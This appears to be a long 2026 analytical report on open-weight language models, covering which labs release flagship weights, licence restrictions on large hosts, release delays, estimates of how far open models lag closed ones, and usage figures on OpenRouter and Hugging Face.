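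Moonshot AI has the clearest recent record of releasing very large open-weight models. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* called K3 the largest and best-performing open-weight model yet. Moonshot has since launched K3.1 and K3.1 Pro. The Straits Times lists K3.1 Pro among recent Chinese launches but does not say whether its weights are open.

The standard K3.1 may well be downloadable, judging by one indirect clue. MiniMax compared the speeds of M4 and K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 chips, using K3.1 figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. An outside firm that measures a model on particular hardware usually has the weights, but SemiAnalysis could have measured someone else's service instead. The comparison did not cover K3.1 Pro.

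Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is in a similar position. RedMonk counted GLM-5.3 among the summer's strongest open models, along with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. By December Z.ai was selling GLM-5.4, and a Bloomberg analyst compared its price with M4's. Given its record, Z.ai has probably released GLM-5.4's weights or will, but in August Alibaba's record would have supported the same prediction about Qwen4-Max.

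Tencent launched Hunyuan 4 (Hy4) in the autumn and a cheaper version, Hy4 flash, in mid-November. It has published the weights of earlier Hunyuan models, but that does not establish whether it has published Hy4's.

DeepSeek released the weights of V3 and R1 when they were its best models. In September 2026, RedMonk still grouped it with Moonshot as an open-weight start-up, so its flagship is probably open. Xiaomi has published the weights of its MiMo models since 2025. Baidu released the weights of its flagship, Ernie 4.5, in June 2025, and ByteDance released those of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, that August. These releases show that both companies are willing to publish weights, but they are weak evidence of whether either company's best model is open at the end of 2026.

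### What RedMonk's count leaves out

RedMonk classes 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open, or about 49 models. It counts every model equally, so Qwen3.8-27B adds as much to the open share as Kimi K3, which is a hundred times larger. Only one of Qwen's twelve releases in six months was a Max model.

The phrase "open in some fashion" also covers very different licence terms. It would include both Qwen3.8 models that Alibaba opened in August, although RedMonk itself describes the larger one's licence as commercially restrictive.

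The count also responds slowly when labs change whether they release their flagships' weights. Suppose RedMonk added six models that have appeared since its survey, three open (Muse Spark Open, Ergo and Qwen4-35B-A3B) and three closed (Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full and Qwen4-Max). Then 52 of 102 models would be open, which is still 51%. Over the same period, Alibaba stopped releasing its flagship's weights and Amazon probably started releasing its own, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to download a leading model.

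### How the labs do on the first two tests

All but one of the eighteen labs in the table, Anthropic, have published the weights of at least one language model. For several labs, though, the release that counts here is more than a year old.

The second test was whether a lab releases the weights of its flagship model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba clearly do not. Amazon appears to release its flagship's weights, and Nvidia, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek probably do. MiniMax has promised to. It is uncertain whether the other eight labs do, including Moonshot and Z.ai, whose previous flagships were open.

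The labs that fail the test include those with the strongest models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full tied for second place at launch on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, The Free Press Journal reports. The other two models in the top three were Anthropic's, and all three were closed. Amazon passes with a model it describes as slightly behind the best.

Results on the second test can also change within months. At the end of August 2026, Alibaba and Moonshot had both recently released the weights of their largest models. It was reasonable to conclude then that leading Chinese labs release their best models, but by mid-November Alibaba no longer did.

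## Under what licences, and how soon after launch, are weights released?

Small open-weight models usually come with a standard software licence that allows almost anything. In 2026 several of the largest ones came with custom licences that don't affect most users but restrict hosting providers, which compete with the developer for paying customers. Chinese labs typically publish weights a week or two after launch. American labs vary more, with some publishing on launch day and others months later.

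### What the licences allow

DeepSeek's R1 has an MIT licence, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B have Apache 2.0. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. Apache 2.0 gives the same freedoms but requires people who pass on a changed copy to state that they changed it. It also licenses any patents that the contributors hold on the work, and users lose that patent licence if they sue over patents in the work.

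Neither licence treats a large company differently from a student. The custom licences do, usually above some number of users or amount of revenue.

| Model | Who faces extra conditions | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss, Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | Nothing extra |
| Llama | Companies with 700 million monthly users or more | Get a separate licence from Meta |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" |
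| Kimi K3 | The same products | Display the name "Kimi K3" |
| | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Get a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants with over $50 million in revenue in 12 months | Get a separate licence from Alibaba |
| Ergo | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue | Get a separate agreement with Amazon |

Meta's limit is so high that it affects only the largest technology companies, as the news site Forkast points out. Moonshot's first condition was also mild. The Kimi K2 licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the MIT text plus one sentence about displaying the model's name.

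The K3 licence, published with the weights in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, keeps that rule and adds a much stricter one for "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to a language model and give customers meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that use a model only inside particular features, and services that only pass requests to someone else's servers. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and together they take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company needs Moonshot's agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose.

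This clause counts all of a group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, and covers every commercial use, not just hosting. An online retailer with a small hosting subsidiary would need permission even to put K3 in a shopping assistant. Both Kimi licences set a threshold of $20 million, but K2's applies to a single product's monthly revenue and K3's to a whole group's annual revenue. The newsletter Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

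Alibaba's custom licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 is similar but has a higher threshold. It also covers "AI work assistants" but exempts internal use and some single-purpose tools, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Before the release, Alibaba reportedly planned to take a share of large hosts' revenue, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights*.

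Alibaba had restricted a large model before it issued this licence, which Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) presents as a departure from the company's use of Apache 2.0. In September 2024 it released its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under a custom licence with a limit of 100 million monthly users (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Qwen License Agreement 2024*). According to Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026), all its new models had Apache licences by July 2025. Alibaba has therefore loosened its terms once and then tightened them again.

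Mistral also sets stricter terms for its larger models. In December 2025 it released the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0 but barred companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using the 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2, even internally. This is stricter than Moonshot's or Alibaba's terms, which let a company of any size use the model internally.

Revenue limits conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, which forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. It is less clear whether K2's display rule does. ScanCode LicenseDB classifies K2's licence as "Permissive", but Willison and RedMonk both say it isn't open source.

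### What a host with $50 million in revenue may sell

Suppose a hosting provider called Harrow Cloud has taken in exactly $50 million over the past 12 months, its best year so far, and has no affiliates.

The Apache licence puts few limits on what Harrow can do with Qwen3.8-27B. Harrow can sell access through an API, fine-tune the model for customers and sell altered copies, all without paying Alibaba. If it gives customers the weights, it must include the licence and notices and mark any changes.

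Harrow is well over the limit for Kimi K3. Its programmers may still use the model at work, since the licence exempts internal use. But Harrow may not sell access to K3 from its own servers or build K3 into a paid product until it has an agreement with Moonshot. It could instead buy access from Moonshot or one of Moonshot's certified partners, because the licence exempts this use too.

Harrow may sell access to the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, but its revenue is barely within the licence's limit. Forkast and eWeek report that the restriction applies to revenue above $50 million, and Baseten, a hosting provider, gives its customers the same figure. One more sale could put Harrow over the limit, so it would be wise to negotiate with Alibaba before building a business on the model.

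An agreement can also add restrictions for the host's customers. Databricks forbids customers to use the Kimi models it hosts, or their outputs, to build competing AI systems. The public K3 licence has no such ban, so someone who uses a Kimi model through a host can have fewer rights than someone who downloads K3.

### How common are permissive terms?

Hugging Face found in August 2026 that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences, which let companies adapt them and deploy them commercially. TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) cites Chinese state television for this finding.

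This figure is compatible with strict terms on the largest models because, like RedMonk's count of open models, it gives every model equal weight. "Fairly permissive" is also a loose category that could include K2's licence and perhaps even K3's, since a company that isn't in the hosting business can use K3 commercially without paying Moonshot.

The finding is encouraging for a company that wants to build on a capable Chinese model, but it is little guide to what a large host is allowed to do with the best ones. The licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, for example, both restrict hosts.

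### Does copyright cover weights?

Software licences such as MIT rely on copyright. The law forbids copying a protected work without permission, and the licence gives that permission on certain conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions can lose the permission. RedMonk notes that it is legally unsettled whether copyright applies to weights. If it doesn't, people may not need permission to copy them, and a licence's conditions become much harder to enforce.

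The doubt arises because copyright protects human expression, and a program computes the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Developers choose the model's design, training data and training method, so a court could decide that their choices shaped the weights enough to earn protection. It could also treat the weights as the output of a mechanical process with no author. Licence writers also disagree about what weights are. Moonshot's licence defines them as part of the "Software", whereas LF AI & Data, a branch of the non-profit Linux Foundation, recommends licensing them as data.

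Whether copyright covers the weights matters most for licences that restrict people. Suppose Harrow ignores the K3 licence and sells access to the model. If copyright covers the weights, Moonshot can sue Harrow for infringement, wherever Harrow got its copy, and can ask websites to remove unauthorised copies. If it doesn't, Moonshot would probably have to show that Harrow agreed to a contract and broke it.

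Some licences include a clause to secure that agreement in advance. The 2024 Qwen licence treats anyone who clicks to agree, or who uses or distributes any part of the model, as having accepted its terms. The K3 licence has no such clause. Like the MIT licence, it grants permission subject to conditions, so a host that copied the weights from a third party could argue that it never agreed to anything. Moonshot's code is easier to protect because copyright clearly covers software, but a host can run K3 with independent software such as vLLM.

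Large hosts have reasons to sign agreements anyway. A lawsuit is expensive even for the winner, and a host that wants early access to the next model needs good relations with its developer. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The matching prices are weak evidence that the hosts were paying Moonshot for permission, since they may have charged that much because customers would pay it.

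### The OpenMDW licence

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW, a licence for AI models, partly because it was unclear how existing licences applied to them. A release may contain weights, code, data and documents, each possibly subject to different rights. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) explains that existing licences were written mainly for software and may not clearly cover the rest. Researchers who wanted to share models also struggled to work out which licence to use for each part.

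OpenMDW covers everything in the release. It lets people deal in the materials "without restriction" under any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, as long as they keep the licence and notices when they pass the materials on. It also places no conditions on the model's outputs, which most software licences don't cover.

OpenMDW makes the question of whether copyright covers weights much less important for users, though it doesn't settle it. The licence grants any rights that exist in the weights, and if there are none, people were free to use the weights anyway. This approach would not help Moonshot or Alibaba, because they want to restrict what certain companies can do and need a right they can enforce.

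Nvidia has used version 1.1 for 19 models, including some of its Nemotron language models, and the start-ups Arcee AI and Poolside have also adopted it. On 13 August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve that version as an open-source licence.

The main dispute is over what happens to a user who sues. Under Apache 2.0, a user who brings a patent claim over the work loses the patent licence. OpenMDW 1.1 withdraws all its permissions from anyone who brings a patent or copyright claim over the model, unless they were sued first. Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer, gave the example of a programmer who believes a model was trained on their code and now produces infringing copies of it. If the programmer sued a distributor of the model, they would lose their licence to the model and to any software that came with it. Fontana could not think of an approved licence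 that worked this way.

Supporters of OpenMDW cited an approved licence, CAL-1.0, as a precedent, but a reply in *For Approval* objected that its clause also depends on patent suits. In another message, the Linux Foundation's side stressed that it wanted OpenMDW judged as an ordinary software licence, not by a special standard for AI. The objection seems fair, since many programmers think AI companies have misused their work, and the clause would give those programmers more to lose by going to court.

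The Initiative had not decided by early September, when RedMonk counted more than 90 messages in the discussion and thought the application might fail because of the objections. It is unclear whether the Initiative has approved the licence since then.

### How long users wait for the weights

RedMonk finds that Chinese labs typically provide weights within 10 to 14 days, while American labs often take a hundred days or more, if they release them at all. As a check on this finding, the table shows the delay for individual models, counted from the day people could first use each one.

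| Model | First available | Weights released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| Baidu Ernie 4.5 | Mid-March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | About 3½ months |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | None |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 9 days |
| Meta Muse Spark | April 2026 | 15 October 2026 (later version) | About 6 months |
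| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | None |

The two large Chinese models from 2026 fit RedMonk's range well, though Baidu took far longer in 2025. The length of the wait depends on the starting date. Enterprise DNA's *Qwen3.8-Max Is Live* notes that Alibaba previewed the model on 19 July, which would make the wait 24 days, but a preview is of little use to someone who can't yet run the model.

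The American models fit the pattern less well. Amazon and OpenAI released weights on the first day because they had designed those models to be open. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and opened a later version, so the six months overstate the wait for that version. A long American delay may therefore reflect a company changing its mind about a closed model. Ergo and Muse Spark Open also appeared after RedMonk's survey, and so few examples can't establish a new average.

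The starting date can greatly change the measured delay. RedMonk gives 96 days for Llama 3.1, which matches the time from April 2024, when Meta announced that it was still training its largest Llama 3 model, to July, when it released the finished model. Customers were not using a closed version in the meantime, so the delay by the measure used here was zero.

An average delay also leaves out models whose weights are never released, which may include Qwen4-Max. MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights within a few weeks, which could be longer than the usual 14 days. RedMonk thinks such delays were once meant for safety reviews and are now more likely to have commercial reasons, though MiniMax says its delay is for safety reviews.

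Whatever the reason for a delay, the developer is the only seller of its model until the weights are released. Moonshot had 11 days to sell K3 without competition from other hosts, and its licence then let it set terms for the large ones. Amazon released Ergo's weights on launch day but also put a condition on large hosts, so they did not have an automatic right to sell the model.

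## How close are open-weight models to the best closed ones, and how widely are they used?

In 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had three to eight months earlier. Estimates vary because evaluators use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match. Estimates of use vary even more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, the most used models in August 2026 were mostly open and Chinese, but closed models had accounted for nearly all the revenue there a year earlier.

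### How to measure a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well and the open model's own release.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, has applied this method to open-weight models released since May 2024. Testing firms often revise their indexes, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, so he uses one fixed version of an index from Artificial Analysis. HeadTopics, summarising an article from the Japanese site Gigazine, gives these lags, counted to the day each model's weights came out:

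| Open-weight model | Lag on release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days after its release, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 175-day figure applies only to Ergo, because people could already download K3.1 Pro when Amazon released Ergo.

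The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model. Suppose a company runs Kimi K3 from 27 July, when its weights came out, and switches to K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Its model is 95 days behind at the start and 195 days behind just before the switch, which cuts the lag to 64 days. On average, the company is almost five months behind before it switches, although Moonshot was only two or three months behind each time it released a model. Release-day figures like Raschka's therefore give the shortest lag users will experience.

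### Estimates from Epoch, Mozilla and two governments

The research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It then averaged these daily lags.

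Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It used a generous rule, counting the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November (153.5). Under the strict rule, it was at least five months behind on release. But its margin of error ran from about 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it could count as equal to a more recent model.

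Epoch thinks its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. In October 2025 it found an average lag of three months since January 2023, so the gap widened slightly by its measure.

Mozilla estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, from different data. METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these results and found that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. At that pace, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can.

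Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both continued at their estimated rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. These rates are a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and Epoch's data to May don't show the gap closing. Mozilla puts the ECI gap at five points on 1 September, down from Epoch's average of eight earlier in the year, but that was five weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights, when the gap should be small. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

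*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It compares two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

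The models did less well at attacking simulated company networks, which takes many steps in sequence. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking when it was released. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or struggles to follow a long plan. AISI's overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, is shorter than the six to ten months it found for open models released between January and September 2025.

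The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found some of the longest lags. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, based on tests in five domains. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6.

These estimates are easiest to compare for GLM-5.2 because several evaluators tested it. The table also includes yaroslavvb's result from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability.

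| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Changing only the test thus doubles the measured lag. Open models may be further behind on long tasks, as the results on AISI's networks suggest, and in working with images. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test that requires reasoning about photographs. It also lists a lag of six to seven months on hacking for the newer GLM-5.3, so the four months in the table may be an underestimate even for hacking.

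### How much depends on a single lab

Different Chinese labs have released the best open-weight model at different times. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 took that place the following spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it appeared in June, and K3 followed in July. If any one of these labs had stopped releasing weights, open models would not have fallen much further behind the best closed ones.

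By late November 2026 this was less true. Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on the latest version of its index, while the next open models, Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, had 35 and 33. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the best open model would have scored 11 points lower. The table lists only models with downloadable weights, so Moonshot and Tencent had both opened their flagships, which had been in doubt.

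Open models can also trail the frontier yet outperform models from most American labs. In July, the Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* ranked K3 third in the world, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of the best from xAI and Meta.

### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

A lag of a few months can mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how much closed models have improved in that time. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

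The difference was larger in hacking. In April, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

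The two institutes also asked K3 to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Moonshot released K3's weights four days later, when the model was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure.

These comparisons exaggerate the difference for ordinary users. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which customers can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A customer may therefore get more hacking help from K3 than from a more capable closed model that refuses.

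Easy tests can also make models look closer than they are. The table shows some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two Anthropic models, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software problems) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
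| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All three models score close to full marks on the first two tests, so a better model could score only slightly higher. On the last two, the best closed model scores about twice as high as GLM-5.2 or more. A user would barely notice the difference when asking science questions, but would notice it when asking for a large program to be rewritten.

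K3's results vary by task too. According to Mozilla, it ranked first when developers compared website code without knowing which model wrote it. On a test of command-line work, it scored 88.3, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on professional work graded by experts, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means losing about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Mozilla notes that the companies themselves ran most of these tests.

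### Training for benchmarks and distillation

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training the model on similar problems. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. Either way, the score will overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar work. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and keeps private.

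*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. According to the analysis, private tests might overstate the gap because the people who run them often use outside hosting providers to keep the questions secret, and some providers may run a model badly. This concern doesn't apply to PortBench, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

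Training for benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, though. ExploitBench is public, so any developer could prepare for it, yet GLM-5.2 did poorly on it. Both the difficulty of the task and whether the questions are secret seem to matter.

Distillation could have a similar effect, because a distilled model may do well on the kinds of question the stronger model's answers covered and less well on others. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests this could explain why K3 is weak at hacking and mathematics. Closed models often refuse hacking requests, so there would be few good answers to copy. But a model would also be weak at hacking if its lab had spent little effort on it.

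Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. This doesn't rule out some distillation, and outsiders can't determine how much took place, if any, because Moonshot has not published its training data.

Experienced users thought K3 lagged by more than the 95 days on Raschka's measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and guessed six. He thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" and probably better at benchmarks than at practical work. According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, found in July that in coding sessions K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. Ball works for a competitor, but his estimate is similar to Mowshowitz's and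 fits the results on private tests.

### What an organisation can run on its own hardware

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones usually assume that a hosting provider runs the open model. An organisation that wants to keep its data on its own machines may have to use a weaker model because of the hardware required. The weights of Moonshot's K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot distributes them at a little over half a byte per parameter. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for K3, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips.

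Mozilla reported that in September the best open model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A hospital that runs models only on its own modest hardware will probably be closer to a year behind the frontier than four months.

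### Use on OpenRouter, by tokens and by revenue

Companies were already moving from expensive models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, were open-weight, and that Chinese labs had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek also became the platform's leading developer by number of requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

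Closed models nevertheless took 96% of customer spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited by Tom's Hardware. The figure is old, and open models have gained users since. But open models can easily process a large share of tokens and earn a small share of revenue, because their prices are so much lower. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token hacking test cost about $85 on Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. If customers ran three such tests on V4-Pro for every one on Opus, the open model would process 75% of the tokens and earn 4% of the revenue.

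DeepSeek raised its prices in August, which narrowed the price difference. K3 is not especially cheap either. It costs an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis figures cited by The Decoder. K3's price per token is lower, but it uses many tokens.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them, which makes them more likely than other users to pick a cheap one. The figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly, companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts, and anyone who runs downloaded weights. Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter is therefore good evidence that price-conscious developers like them, but we can't infer much from it about AI use as a whole.

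Use was more balanced in Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, where 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The survey counts a developer who tried an open model once the same as one who depends on it, and open models reached production (use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. More developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge (27%) than said that performance was not good enough (17%).

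### Downloads and derived models on Hugging Face

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads between February 2025 and February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which summarises Hugging Face's spring report. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which also relies mainly on Hugging Face data, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Hugging Face's download counts cover only models with public weights, so they show which open models are popular but not how open models compare with closed ones.

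Very small models, those with fewer than a billion parameters, make up 83% of all downloads to date, and no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). These small models typically do narrow jobs, such as sorting text or helping a search engine find related documents. Software often downloads them automatically, so one user can generate thousands of downloads. A hosting provider, by contrast, can download K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. Download counts therefore greatly understate the use of large models, and a country's share of downloads is a poor guide to whose large models people prefer.

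Developers make derived models by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise altering someone else's weights. These models are better evidence of influence because somebody had to choose the original. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family, according to *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China (Luong, 2026). Qwen's range of sizes helps, since few developers can afford to alter a model as large as K3.

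Many of these derivatives probably have hardly any users. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads.

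## Why have Chinese labs released their strongest models, and why are some now holding back?

Publishing a strong model helps a lab that has few chips and few customers abroad, because other companies can run the model and sell it to people the lab would never have reached. Many Chinese labs were in that position when they began releasing weights. Once a lab can serve its own customers, it gives up more revenue by releasing its models. This may be why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, but Alibaba did not explain the decision in its press release.

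### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later. Demand had come close to the limits of its computing capacity within 48 hours of the launch, according to a company statement quoted by Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added capacity. It also split its subscription into one for general use and one for programming to spread the load, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

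Every answer from a model takes computing time, and US export controls make it hard for Chinese labs to buy the best chips. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, according to Bloomberg estimates cited by Luong. Bank of America put the Chinese figure higher, at $98 billion.

Once a model's weights are public, American companies can run it on chips that its Chinese developer could not buy. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said opening K3 would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in", as quoted in Krywko's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Seven hosting providers offered K3 the day its weights came out. Three days later, Microsoft's cloud customers could use it through the hosting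 provider Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

But Interconnected reports that Moonshot had promised the weights when it launched K3, so the July shortage did not cause the release. Moonshot may have expected a shortage, since it knew how many chips it had. In the announcement that accompanied the weights, however, it said it aimed to speed up the spread of advanced AI and help research towards artificial general intelligence, and it mentioned its limited computing power only when describing how it had trained K3 efficiently.

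A chip shortage does reduce the income a developer loses by publishing its weights. Suppose 300 companies want to use a model and its developer has enough chips to serve 100. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host the model for the 200 it would have had to turn away. Some of its own 100 customers may switch to those hosts, but others are waiting to take their place. A developer with enough chips to serve all 300 would lose income each time a customer switched.

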